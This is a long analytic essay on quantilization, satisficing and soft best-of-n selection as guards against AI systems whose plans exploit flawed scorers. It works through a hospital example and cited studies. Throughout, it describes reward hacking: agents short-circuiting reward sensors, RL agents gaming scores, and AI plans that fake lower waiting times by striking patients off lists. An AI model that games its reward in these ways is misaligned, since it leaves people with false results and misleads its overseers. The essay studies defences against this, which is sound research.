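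The main attraction of satisficing in ethics is that one act can be better than another without being required. The reference entry *Satisficing* gives the example of charitable giving, where most people would say that donating 50% is better than donating 5%, but that nobody has to do it. A theory that requires only good-enough results can accept both judgments, while one that requires the best possible results can't.

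Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version of satisficing consequentialism permits too much, because it lets people go out of their way to prevent a better outcome. Suppose a manager replaces a plan accurately scored at 94, just before it takes effect, with one worth 80. Under such a theory, the manager has done nothing wrong if 80 is good enough. Some defenders allow the worse outcome only when the better one would demand a personal sacrifice, but Bradley argues that this doesn't rescue the theory. Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, instead applies the limit to effort rather than results. People must do the most good they can with the limited willpower that morality demands, so they may not block a better outcome when doing so saves no effort.

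The critics have the stronger case when the chooser knows which option is better. If a manager has accurate scores of 94 and 80 for two plans, and patients would benefit from the difference, "80 is enough" doesn't justify choosing the 80. But someone choosing among AI proposals by an imperfect score often doesn't know that the higher-scoring plan is better. Even a committed maximiser can accept distrust of very high scores as a reason for not choosing the highest-scoring plan. That distrust has to be based on facts about the scorer, though, not on being content with 80.

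### Why the first passing plan is a random draw from the top

Satisficing looks quite different from a random draw from the top fraction, but under the right conditions the two are the same rule. Suppose the AI system generates each plan independently from the same base distribution, and let *a* be the share of that distribution that reaches the threshold. The hospital adopts a passing plan *x* on the *k*th try if the first *k* − 1 plans fail and the next one is *x*. This has probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ⁻¹ × *p*(*x*). Adding up over all possible *k* gives

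*p*(*x*) × (1 + (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + …) = *p*(*x*)/*a*.

Under this rule, plans below the threshold have probability zero. Accepting the first passing plan is the same as drawing at random from the top fraction *q* of plans, with *q* equal to *a*, the share of plans that would pass. If a fifth of all plans would pass, a hospital that accepts the first passing plan is drawing at random from the top fifth without ranking anything. Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling and use it to draw from part of a distribution. It makes no plan more than 1/*a* times as likely as it was before selection, and the guarantees for random draws rely on this limit.

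The result also holds if the hospital stops after a fixed number of plans, as long as one of them passes. If one in five plans passes, there is about an 11% chance that none of the first ten will, in which case the hospital needs a fallback.

The randomness comes entirely from the proposer. In the earlier table of plans A to J, E, G and I pass a threshold of 79. Someone who reads the finished table from the top will always choose E. To give each of the three a one-third chance, they would have to shuffle the table first.

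In the running example, a fifth of the ordinary plans and all of the exploits meet a threshold of 80. Together they make up 0.999 × 20% + 0.1% ≈ 20.1% of the base distribution. The adopted plan is an exploit 0.1/20.1 ≈ 0.5% of the time. Otherwise it is an ordinary plan worth 90 on average, so the expected true value is 0.995 × 90 − 0.005 × 1,000 ≈ 84.6 points.

| Threshold | Plans that pass | Chance of adopting an exploit | Expected true value |
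|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 48.95 |
| 50 | 50.1% | 0.2% | 72.9 |
| 80 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 84.6 |
| 85 | 15.1% | 0.7% | 85.3 |
| 90 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 84.1 |
| 95 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 76.0 |
| 99 | 1.1% | 9.1% | −0.5 |

These values don't deduct anything for generating plans. The best of them occurs at a threshold of about 85. As with maximising, the risk of an exploit is equivalent to losing about 1.1 points for each further plan, and the search-cost formula with *c* = 1.1 gives *t* ≈ 85. If generating each plan also deducts 2 points, *c* rises to 3.1 and the best threshold falls to about 75.

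A hospital unaware of exploits would base its threshold only on the 2 points it loses per plan and arrive at 80, which happens to work well. If it lost only a hundredth of a point per plan, the formula would give a threshold of 98.6. The hospital would then read about 66 plans on average, adopt an exploit 6.6% of the time and get a plan with an expected true value of about 27 points. Losing points to search is therefore a good reason to satisfice, but it protects against exploits only while the loss per plan is large, and AI systems make it small.

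Simon's suggestion for adjusting the aspiration level makes this worse. He expected the level to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find, until few options remain satisfactory. With a reliable scorer, that is a sensible way to learn what is achievable. But if the hospital raised its threshold whenever a plan passed quickly, it would move down the table, and above 100 only exploits would pass.

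### Where the equivalence breaks down

A threshold divides plans into acceptable and unacceptable, but it doesn't determine which acceptable plan the hospital gets. Simon made this point about chess. If several moves force checkmate, nobody can predict which one a player will choose without a theory of the order in which the player considers them. The choice hardly matters in chess, since all of those moves win, but it matters a great deal to the hospital because the plans that pass a threshold of 80 include both excellent ones and exploits worth −1,000. When the AI system draws plans independently, exploits come first only 0.5% of the time. That figure no longer applies if the system searches internally and shows the hospital a single plan that meets the threshold, because the system could then present an exploit every time and still comply with the instruction.

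People sometimes try to remove this vagueness by asking for the plan most likely to reach the threshold, but that turns the system back into a maximiser. If every outcome at or above the threshold has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, an option's expected utility is the probability that it reaches the threshold. Maximising that probability therefore maximises expected utility. Artinger and colleagues note this equivalence when discussing a 1968 model by Karl Borch, in which a decision-maker tries to minimise the probability of bankruptcy.

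For example, suppose the hospital wants recorded waits to fall by at least 80 points. Evening clinics have a 90% chance of achieving this, and better scheduling of the scanners has a 93% chance. Striking patients off the list has a 99.9% chance, because it changes the records directly. A chooser who accepts the first plan with at least a 90% chance may well end up with one of the honest plans. A system that maximises the chance will always strike patients off. The modest target of 80 points doesn't restrain it, since there is nearly always something more that could be done to make success a little more certain. (Building another, more single-minded agent to do the job is one possibility.)

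The equivalence also fails when the proposer revises a plan until it passes. Many people use language models this way, repeatedly reporting the score and asking for an improvement. The drafts are then no longer independent draws from the base distribution, because each depends on the previous draft's score. Suppose a fifth of ordinary revisions still reach 80, but pressure to raise the score makes one revision in 20 an exploit, up from one in 1,000. Each revision then has a 0.95 × 20% = 19% chance of being an ordinary plan that passes and a 5% chance of being an exploit. The hospital would adopt an exploit 5/24 ≈ 21% of the time, and the expected true value would be about −137 points, even though the threshold is the same as before and about as many plans pass.

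To keep the equivalence, the hospital can make the same request for a completely new plan each time, without telling the AI system how earlier plans scored. It should also leave the threshold out of the request. If the request includes the threshold of 80, the plans may still be independent, but exploits may be more common among them than among the plans the hospital used to estimate its risk.

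## Drawing at random from the top fraction

Taylor introduced the top-fraction draw in 2015, under the name quantilizer, as a design for AI agents that pursue a goal without looking for the most extreme way to reach it. Her paper's abstract describes an agent that trades stocks to make money, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would score trades by expected utility and start from a base distribution of trades, perhaps weighted by how likely a human trader is to make them. At *q* = 1, it trades like the human. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it behaves more like a maximiser that considers only trades the human might conceivably make.

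LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is fair for an agent acting in the world, since nobody has a list of everything a person might do and how likely each action is. Choosing among AI proposals is easier, because the AI system supplies the base distribution by generating options.

### Drawing from a finite pool

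In practice, the chooser generates *n* options independently, ranks them by score and draws one of the top *k* with equal probability. A hospital that generates 100 plans and draws from the best ten approximates a top-fraction draw with *q* = *k*/*n* = 0.1.

A true top-fraction draw makes no option more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and the same limit holds exactly for the approximation. An option *x* appears in the pool *np*(*x*) times on average, and each appearance is chosen with probability at most 1/*k*. The chance of choosing *x* is therefore at most *np*(*x*)/*k*, which equals *p*(*x*)/*q* because *k* = *qn*.

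A small pool lowers the score a little. A true draw from the top tenth picks an option whose percentile averages 0.950, while a draw from the best ten of 100 averages 0.946. Best-of-ten is the same procedure with *n* = 10 and *k* = 1, and it has the same cap of ten, but its winner's percentile averages only 0.909.

The pool must contain at least 1/*q* options, so a draw from the top millionth takes at least a million proposals. An agent that needs such a small fraction would have to search for high-scoring options instead of sampling them, and the cap would then no longer follow from the procedure.

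### What the ratio cap guarantees

Let *h*(*x*) be the *hidden cost* of an option, the amount by which its score exceeds its true value. If the score doesn't exceed the true value, *h*(*x*) is zero. Let *H* be the average hidden cost under the base distribution, and let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the rule chooses *x*. Since *P*(*x*) ≤ *p*(*x*)/*q* for every option and *h*(*x*) is never negative,

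∑ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) ∑ *p*(*x*)*h*(*x*) = *H*/*q*.

So the expected hidden cost of a draw from the top tenth is at most ten times the base level, and for the top hundredth it is at most 100 times the base level. An option is never worth less than its score minus its hidden cost, which gives a floor for the result:

expected true value ≥ expected score − *H*/*q*.

The proof doesn't depend on knowing which options have hidden costs, so the chooser doesn't need to recognise a bad one. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though the picker can't tell whether any particular apple is rotten.

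In the running example, only the exploits have a hidden cost, which is 1,110 points each. One plan in 1,000 is an exploit, so *H* is 1.11 points.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of adopting an exploit | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.1 | 1.11 | 48.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 75.1 | 2.22 | 72.9 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 95.2 | 11.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 100.6 | 111 | −10.4 |
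| 0.001 | 100% | 110 | 1,110 | −1,000 |

The true values at *q* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1 match those for satisficing with thresholds of 50 and 90, which accept almost the same top fractions. In every row, the hidden cost is *H*/*q*, the most it could be however the same costs were distributed among the plans, because the exploits outrank all the ordinary plans and so always fall inside the top fraction.

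*Embedded Agency* warns that people may be tempted to push this kind of setting too far, because performance seems to improve until it fails, possibly without warning. In the table, the expected score keeps rising as *q* falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while the true value collapses, so the choice of *q* needs separate consideration.

Drawing at random also makes a large pool much less dangerous. With 100 plans, drawing from the ten highest-scoring gives an expected true value of 83.6 points, compared with −5.6 for taking the top one.

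*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a smaller example of the same problem. A language model gives one of three answers, two with probability 49% each and the third with probability 2%. The reward puts 60% of its weight on how acceptable an answer is and 40% on a spurious feature. Among the model's usual answers, higher reward goes with higher acceptability, but the spurious feature gives the rare third answer the highest reward of all. A maximiser would always give that answer. A random draw from the top half would give it 4% of the time and the better of the two common answers 96% of the time. A draw from the top 2% would give it every time.

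### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the top-fraction draw is the best rule of its kind. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem, whose proof has two steps.

A rule's worst case depends only on *r*, the largest factor by which it raises any option's probability. The worst case occurs when all the hidden cost is on the option whose probability rises by that factor, and the rule then multiplies the base cost by exactly *r*.

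Among all rules whose largest ratio is at most 1/*q*, the top-fraction draw has the highest expected score, because it gives the top-scoring option as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next one, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1.

To apply the theorem to the ten plans A to J from the first example, suppose their average hidden cost is at most 6 points. Each plan is a tenth of the base distribution, so the ten costs can add up to 60 points, all of which may fall on one plan.

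| Rule | Expected score | Worst expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top plan, G | 94 | 60 | 34 |
| Draw from the top 0.2 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Draw from the top 0.3 | 87 | 20 | 67 |
| Draw from the top 0.4 | 83.5 | 15 | 68.5 |
| Draw from all ten | 60 | 6 | 54 |

A draw among G, E, I and D guarantees 68.5 points on average, and no other lottery over the ten plans guarantees more.

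The theorem assumes that the chooser can put a limit on *H* but does not know how the cost is distributed. It also assumes that score and hidden cost share a unit, so that one can be subtracted from the other. It covers only options that the proposer might generate. If a rule can choose something with zero probability under the base distribution, limiting *H* does not limit the damage. Carey notes that this problem affects many methods that blend imitation with optimisation. When the options form a continuum, each one has zero base probability, so a method that picks the single option with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the base can lose any amount.

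### Whether there is any reason to randomise

The expected-utility argument for maximising is also an objection to drawing lots. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove a version of this for committees that rank grant proposals. If the committee knows the joint probability distribution of review scores and true quality, then for any utility function, some fixed rule for turning scores into a ranking does at least as well on average as any random rule.

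The ten plans illustrate this too. Suppose the hospital knows that the 60 points of hidden cost are equally likely to fall on any of the ten. Each plan then loses 6 points on average, so G is worth 88 and the draw from the top 0.4 is worth 77.5. Randomising therefore loses 10.5 points on average. If the hospital thought the cost was much more likely to fall on G, it should take E.

The case for randomising therefore applies when the chooser can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, a condition called *Knightian uncertainty*. Goldberg and colleagues assume this condition, and also that the chooser wants the best result in the worst case. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant, and the reviews can't establish which is better. Any fixed choice may be wrong, but a coin toss funds the better proposal half the time, whichever it is.

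In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) apply the same reasoning to an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. The observed reward equals the true reward in most states, but the two can differ in states that are corrupt. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They measure *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent gets per step, on average, than an agent that knows all the true rewards. True rewards lie between 0 and 1.

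No agent can do well without some limit on reward corruption. Every possible world has a counterpart with the same observed rewards but with every true reward *r* replaced by 1 − *r*. The agent can't tell the two apart, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most a fraction *ε* of the states are corrupt, and that good states are common, meaning that for any *δ* between 0 and 1, at most a fraction *δ* of the states have a true reward below *δ*. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Their quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least *δ*, and stays in it. This rule differs slightly from Taylor's because it fixes a reward level and lets the fraction vary.

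The proof takes a few lines. At least a fraction 1 − *δ* of the states pass the threshold, and in the worst case the corrupt states all pass and are worth nothing. The agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most *ε*/(1 − *δ*), and otherwise gets at least *δ*. Its average true reward is therefore at least *δ*(1 − *ε*/(1 − *δ*)). The best threshold is *δ* = 1 − √*ε*, which gives

regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √*ε*)².

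If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, regret is no more than about 0.06. The limit rises to 0.19 at 1% and 0.53 at 10%, so the guarantee is strong only when corruption is rare. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1, and so can a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward. The Bayesian agent settles on one observed reward value that it treats as reliable, and a corrupt state may display that value.

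Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that randomisation "would achieve nothing" if the environment placed the corrupt states at random. They compare their agent to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on shuffled lists but slow on certain orderings, so programmers often shuffle the list first. In the paper's examples of reward errors, the corrupt states were the ones the agent preferred, which would be an unlikely coincidence if corruption were random.

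The hospital's exploits also follow a pattern, and a hospital that knew the pattern wouldn't need to randomise. If it always adopted the tenth-highest-scoring of 100 plans, it could adopt an exploit only when a pool contained at least ten, which almost never happens. Its expected true value would be 90.2 points, against 83.6 for a random draw from the ten highest-scoring plans. But this rule does better only because the scorer's errors are all at the very top. It makes plans around the 91st percentile almost 14 times as likely to be chosen as under the base distribution, so it would do worse than the draw if the errors were around that percentile instead.

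The result of a random draw also depends on what counts as an option. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many routes to one corrupt state and a single route to a good one. If the agent draws from the high-scoring routes, it nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. If it draws between the two states instead, it reaches the good one half the time. A hospital would have the same problem if eight of its ten highest-scoring plans all proposed, in different words, removing patients from the list.

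### A small test in a grid

Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilising agent in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four "goal" tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that here mostly maximised observed reward, and with a "softmax" version that chose moves at random but favoured the promising ones. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The last column of the table shows the result of a fair draw between the corrupt tile and the goal tiles.

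| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, *δ* = 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.8 | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.38 / 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.59 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.74 / 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.72 |

The figures are average true rewards. Q-learning had an observed reward of about 0.92 in every case but almost no true reward. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agent did roughly as well as a fair draw. With one, it did worse at every threshold, and it got almost nothing at the formula's value of *δ* = 0.8. That grid badly violates the assumption that good states are common, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

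Individual runs varied widely. With four goal tiles, the standard deviation was more than 0.3, because the agent commits to one tile and either gets the reward or doesn't. Someone who draws only once can therefore still get a bad result despite a guarantee about the average.

### Regretting the draw

Suppose the hospital draws from the top 40% of its ten plans and gets D, which scores 73. G, which scores 94, is still available. Now that the draw is over, the hospital is choosing between single plans. By its own worst-case standard, D could be worth as little as 73 − 60 = 13 points, while G would be worth at least 94 − 60 = 34. The reasoning that justified the draw therefore seems to justify ignoring its result and adopting G.

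The reply is that the guarantee applies to the whole procedure. If the hospital would override every draw except G, it is in effect maximising, and its guarantee is 34 points instead of 68.5. To get the higher figure, it has to commit before the draw to accepting the result, just as someone who agrees to a coin toss can't ask for another after losing.

Goldberg and colleagues separate two standards. A procedure is *ex ante* optimal if it has the best worst-case expectation before the draw. It is *ex post* valid if it never selects a proposal while rejecting a clearly better one, meaning one whose lowest plausible quality is higher than the selected proposal's highest plausible quality. Drawing evenly among all proposals above a threshold can fail the second standard, which would give a committee good reason to regret funding the weaker proposal.

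D passes this test under the assumptions behind the top-fraction draw. A hidden drawback may put any plan's true value up to 60 points below its score, so G's true value lies between 34 and 94 and D's between 13 and 73. These ranges overlap, so the hospital can't show that G is better. If it knew that no score was off by more than a few points, it could show this. The regret would then be justified, and the hospital shouldn't have drawn lots.

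This reply works only if the hidden losses are set before the draw. If something can respond to the plan after the hospital chooses it, and can make that plan lose all 60 points, the draw guarantees 83.5 − 60 = 23.5 points, while taking G would guarantee 34.

### When the score can also be too low

Carey examined what happens to the guarantee if some options are better than their scores. The part of an option's true value that the score leaves out, *V*(*x*) − *S*(*x*), is called its *unscored value* here and its implicit reward in Carey's work. It is negative for options with hidden costs and positive for options with hidden benefits. Carey assumes that the base distribution's average unscored value is at least −*L* for some known loss *L*. He reasons that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions, but will then show them in the demonstrations.

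If no option has an unscored value above some limit *b*, then

expected true value ≥ expected score − *L*/*q* − (1 − *q*)*b*/*q*.

With *b* = 0 this is Taylor's result. The last term grows quickly. For the hospital's draw from the top tenth, with an expected score of 95.2 and *L* = 1.11, the floor falls from 84.1 to −5.9 if plans can be worth up to 10 points more than their scores. This is because 10 points of unscored benefit on each plan in the lower nine tenths could offset a loss of about 101 points on each plan in the top tenth. The average over all plans would still look nearly harmless, but the draw would pick only from the top tenth, where the losses are.

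Without an upper limit, the guarantee disappears. The rule's expected result can be arbitrarily bad if an option it makes more likely is enormously harmful and one it makes less likely is beneficial enough to keep the base average the same. The only safe strategy is then imitation, which here means adopting an unselected option. This guarantees the average score minus *L*.

In Carey's remaining case, unscored value has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the scorer never overrates an option by more than a fixed amount. Maximising then guarantees the top score minus that amount, and imitation guarantees the average score minus *L*. No rule can guarantee more than the better of these two, and a top-fraction draw is never the best choice. For example, suppose plans score between 0 and 100 with an average of 50, *L* is 2, and no plan is overrated by more than 20 points. Maximising guarantees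 80 points and imitation guarantees 48. If the scorer might instead overrate a plan by 1,000 points, imitation has the better guarantee.

| Limits on unscored value | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| An upper limit only | Top-fraction draw |
| A lower limit only | Maximising or imitation, depending on the numbers |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation |

It is hard to be sure of an upper limit in an open-ended task, since some plans might do far more good than their scores reflect. Taylor also found a related weakness, according to MIRI's announcement: quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

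The problem comes from letting underestimates cancel overestimates. The floor of expected score minus *H*/*q* needs no upper limit, because *H* averages only the overestimates. A hospital that audits a random sample of plans to estimate its risk should likewise add up only the shortfalls. If it finds one plan worth 30 points less than its score and another worth 30 more, it should record an average shortfall of 15 points for the pair rather than zero.

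### Three experiments with demonstrations

Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a score that a learning agent could exploit. Human players provided demonstrations. To build each quantilizer, Carey kept the demonstrations in the top fraction *q* by score and trained a neural network to imitate them. For comparison, Carey trained another network to imitate all the demonstrations and a reinforcement-learning agent to maximise the score.

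In *Mountain Car-RR*, a car sits in a valley between two hills. The goal is to reach the finish on the right as quickly as possible, but the score rewards the car for being far to the right at each moment. The reinforcement-learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished, because it would have stopped earning points if it had. Carey recorded 901 demonstrations by playing the game himself.

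In *Hopper-RR*, a one-legged robot is meant to hop forward for as long as it can without falling. The score is its average forward lean, which correlated with good performance in the human demonstrations. The reinforcement-learning agent leaned forward and fell over. The paper reports 3,835 demonstrations for this task, although the counts for the two demonstrators, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735.

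In *Video Pinball-RR*, the score is the ordinary game score, but the designer doesn't want the player to trap the ball between the two upper bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and earns points. True performance is the game score minus a penalty for the share of time the ball spends there. The reinforcement-learning agent trapped the ball. The 380 demonstrations came from an existing collection of Atari games played by humans.

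The quantilizers had better true performance than the score-maximising agents in all three tasks, but they did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation, while those with larger fractions improved on it little or not at all. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

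These results don't line up with the theory. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the one task of the three in which unscored value has an upper limit, since the penalty can't fall below zero. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, which has no guarantee. But the guarantee only sets a floor, and that floor can be lower than the result of imitation. Quantilization did well in Hopper because the demonstrations with the most forward lean were better.

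Carey points out that his quantilizers only approximate the rule in the theorem, because they learn from a sample of demonstrations. Small samples may have hurt their performance. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very few for a network to learn from. He didn't test this explanation, and the evidence is also limited by having only five training runs per setting. A hospital that draws a finished plan and carries it out avoids the problem, because no model has to learn to imitate the plan.

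### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders already draw lots among proposals that score well, though for different reasons. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) tried it in a fellowship programme from 2018 to 2020 and has allowed it in all its funding schemes since 2021. According to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, evaluators use the lottery only when they can't separate proposals close to the funding line on objective grounds. The first such draw for ordinary project grants, in March 2021, affected nine of 278 proposals. An official writes the number of each tied proposal on paper, puts the papers into opaque capsules and is filmed drawing them one by one from a clear bowl.

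Heyard (2021), in an article on the Swiss method, notes that reviewers agree poorly, particularly about proposals near the funding line. A statistical model combines the panel members' ratings into a ranking and adjusts for members who grade harshly or missed a vote. SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* explains that if the funding line runs through a group of equally good proposals, the committee may draw lots or fund none of them.

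The foundation's main argument is fairness. When evaluators have to break a tie, their unconscious biases may decide it, for example against interdisciplinary or risky work, and a lottery avoids this. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, adds that drawing lots makes the funded projects more diverse and encourages researchers to submit riskier ones. It also stresses that reviewers have to check quality first, because a lottery doesn't take it into account.

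Many funders use random draws for more than breaking ties. Goldberg and colleagues list the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among those that set a minimum quality and draw at random, with equal odds, from all the proposals that meet it. This works like a top-fraction draw, but the funders do it to treat applicants fairly and save reviewers from arguing over differences they can't measure, rather than to guard against proposals with deceptively high scores.

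The Swiss foundation also says that lotteries account for uncertainty about quality. Goldberg and colleagues object that the foundation's statistical model already supplies the probabilities that make randomising unnecessary, so a lottery cannot raise the expected quality of the funded proposals and may lower it. Their method assigns each proposal a range of possible quality, without probabilities, and chooses the lottery with the best worst-case result. In simulations based on real review data, it matched existing methods on average and beat them in the worst case.

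A lottery among truly tied options doesn't lower expected quality, whereas a draw from the top fraction is designed to accept a lower score. Because a tie-break never selects a lower-scoring option, it would not have protected the hospital. No ordinary plan ties with an exploit that scores 110, so the hospital would have adopted the exploit without drawing lots.

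## Softening the choice and discounting doubtful scores

A top-fraction draw gives every option above its cut-off the same chance, whatever its score. When the hospital draws from the top 40% of its ten plans, D (score 73) is as likely to be chosen as G (score 94). Softer rules keep some randomness but favour higher scores. Another approach lowers the scores of options that look unfamiliar, then takes the highest.

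### Soft best-of-*n*

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a rule that lies between adopting an unselected option and taking the top score. The chooser generates *n* options independently, scores them all, and then draws one at random, giving option *x*ᵢ the probability

exp(*S*(*x*ᵢ)/*τ*) / (exp(*S*(*x*₁)/*τ*) + … + exp(*S*(*x*ₙ)/*τ*)).

The *temperature* *τ* is a positive number in the same units as the score. An option that scores *τ* points more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to win. For the ten plans A to J, the rule gives these probabilities:

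| Temperature | G (94) | E (88) | I (79) | D (73) | Other six | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7 |
| 10 | 49.4% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 87.4 |
| 100 | 13.6% | 12.9% | 11.7% | 11.1% | 50.7% | 65.7 |

The rule becomes best-of-*n* as *τ* approaches zero. As *τ* grows without limit, every option in the pool becomes equally likely to be chosen, so the hospital would do no better on average than if it adopted the first plan it received.

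At a temperature of 10, the soft rule has almost the same average score as a draw from the top 0.3, which averages 87, but it picks G much more often. If any one plan could be worth 60 points less than its score, the soft rule guarantees an average true value of about 58 points, while the top-fraction draw guarantees 67.

At any temperature, the soft rule with a pool of *n* options, like best-of-*n*, can make an option at most *n* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. As *n* grows with *τ* fixed, the rule approaches an ideal version in which each option's probability is proportional to *p*(*x*)exp(*S*(*x*)/*τ*). The paper proves that the KL divergence between the ideal and the actual rule is at most ln(1 + *v*/*n*), where *v* is the variance of the exponential weights divided by their squared mean. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a temperature of 10, *v* is about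 4, so the divergence is at most 0.34 nats with ten plans and 0.04 with 100. Lower temperatures need larger pools, because the ideal rule then concentrates on options that a small pool probably lacks.

### A different best rule for each measure of distance

If the base distribution produces an option *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and a selection rule produces it with probability *P*(*x*), then the ratio *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) is how many times as likely the rule makes that option. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch observe that most selection methods amount to choosing a *w* that never falls as the score rises. The best shape for *w* depends on how the chooser measures distance from the base distribution.

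With a ratio cap, the best *w* is a step function that equals the cap above the cut-off and zero below it, as the proof for the top-fraction draw showed.

With a KL penalty, the chooser maximises the expected score minus *τ* times the KL divergence. Per unit of base probability, a small increase in *w*(*x*) raises the expected score at the rate *S*(*x*) and the penalty at the rate *τ*(ln *w*(*x*) + 1). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every option, since otherwise moving probability between options would improve the result. So ln *w*(*x*) equals *S*(*x*)/*τ* plus a constant, which gives the exponential weights of soft best-of-*n* with a very large pool.

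The third measure is the chi-squared divergence, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define as half the average of (*w* − 1)² under the base distribution. If the chooser subtracts *β* times this quantity from the expected score, raising *w*(*x*) costs *β*(*w*(*x*) − 1). The same argument then gives

*w*(*x*) = (*S*(*x*) − *z*)/*β* above a cut-off *z*, and zero below it.

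The chooser sets *z* so that the probabilities add up to 1. Above the cut-off, *w* rises in a straight line.

The three measures treat large ratios very differently. Under KL, moving a ratio from 10 to 20 raises the marginal penalty by the same amount as moving it from 1 to 2. Under chi-squared, the first move raises it ten times as much as the second. A ratio cap allows any ratio up to the limit without penalty and rules out anything higher.

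Best-of-ten, the benchmark here, has a largest ratio of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 2.13 and a KL divergence of 1.40 nats. The table shows the average percentile each rule can reach without exceeding best-of-ten on the measure in the first column. The exponential weights here apply to percentiles, which is the same as applying them to scores when the scores are evenly spread.

| Measure held equal | Top-fraction draw | Linear above a cut-off | Best-of-ten | Exponential weights |
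|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio (10) | **95.0** | 93.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| Chi-squared (2.13) | 90.5 | **91.6** | 90.9 | 90.5 |
| KL (1.40 nats) | 87.7 | 90.1 | 90.9 | **91.0** |

Under a cap of 10, the draw from the top tenth is clearly best. If the limit is instead best-of-ten's KL divergence, the draw has to widen to the top 24.6% and comes last, while best-of-ten is within 0.05 percentile points of the best possible result. This fits the claim by Gui and colleagues that best-of-*n* is optimal for trading KL divergence against win rate, which is the chance of outscoring an unselected option and equals the average percentile.

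Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so its expected score can fall further below the highest possible at the same KL divergence when the gaps between scores are uneven. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible answers, where the best one has a probability of 5% and scores far above the others. In that example, the expected score from best-of-*n* stays noticeably below the optimum until *n* reaches about 50.

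### What each limit assumes about the scorer's errors

Besides expected scores, the chooser wants to know how much hidden cost each limit allows. A rule's expected hidden cost is the average of *w*(*x*)*h*(*x*) under the base distribution, and each limit controls it under a different condition.

A ratio cap of 1/*q* limits the expected hidden cost to at most *H*/*q*, where *H* is the mean hidden cost under the base distribution, so the chooser only needs to know that *H* is small.

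For chi-squared, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

expected hidden cost ≤ √(average of *w*² × average of *h*²).

The average of *w*² is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. The chooser therefore needs a limit on the average *squared* hidden cost, which gives more weight to rare large errors.

For KL, the bound is

expected hidden cost ≤ (KL + ln(average of exp(*sh*)))/*s*, for any *s* > 0.

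This follows from the exponential solution above, with *sh* in place of the score. It is useful only if the average of exp(*sh*) is finite for some *s*, which requires very large errors to be exponentially rare. Statisticians call errors with this property *light-tailed*.

At the hospital, a rule with a ratio cap of 10 can adopt an exploit at most 1% of the time. A rule that only has to match best-of-ten's chi-squared divergence could do so up to 6.6% of the time, and one that only has to match its KL divergence could do so up to 29% of the time. The expected hidden losses at those limits are 11, 74 and 322 points, respectively.

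These are worst cases, and the actual rules do better. In the next table, each rule is set so that the ordinary plans it adopts are worth 90 points on average.

| Rule | Exploits become likelier by a factor of | Chance of adopting an exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-fraction draw, cut-off 80 | 5.0 | 0.5% | 84.6 |
| Linear weights above 70 | 8.8 | 0.9% | 80.4 |
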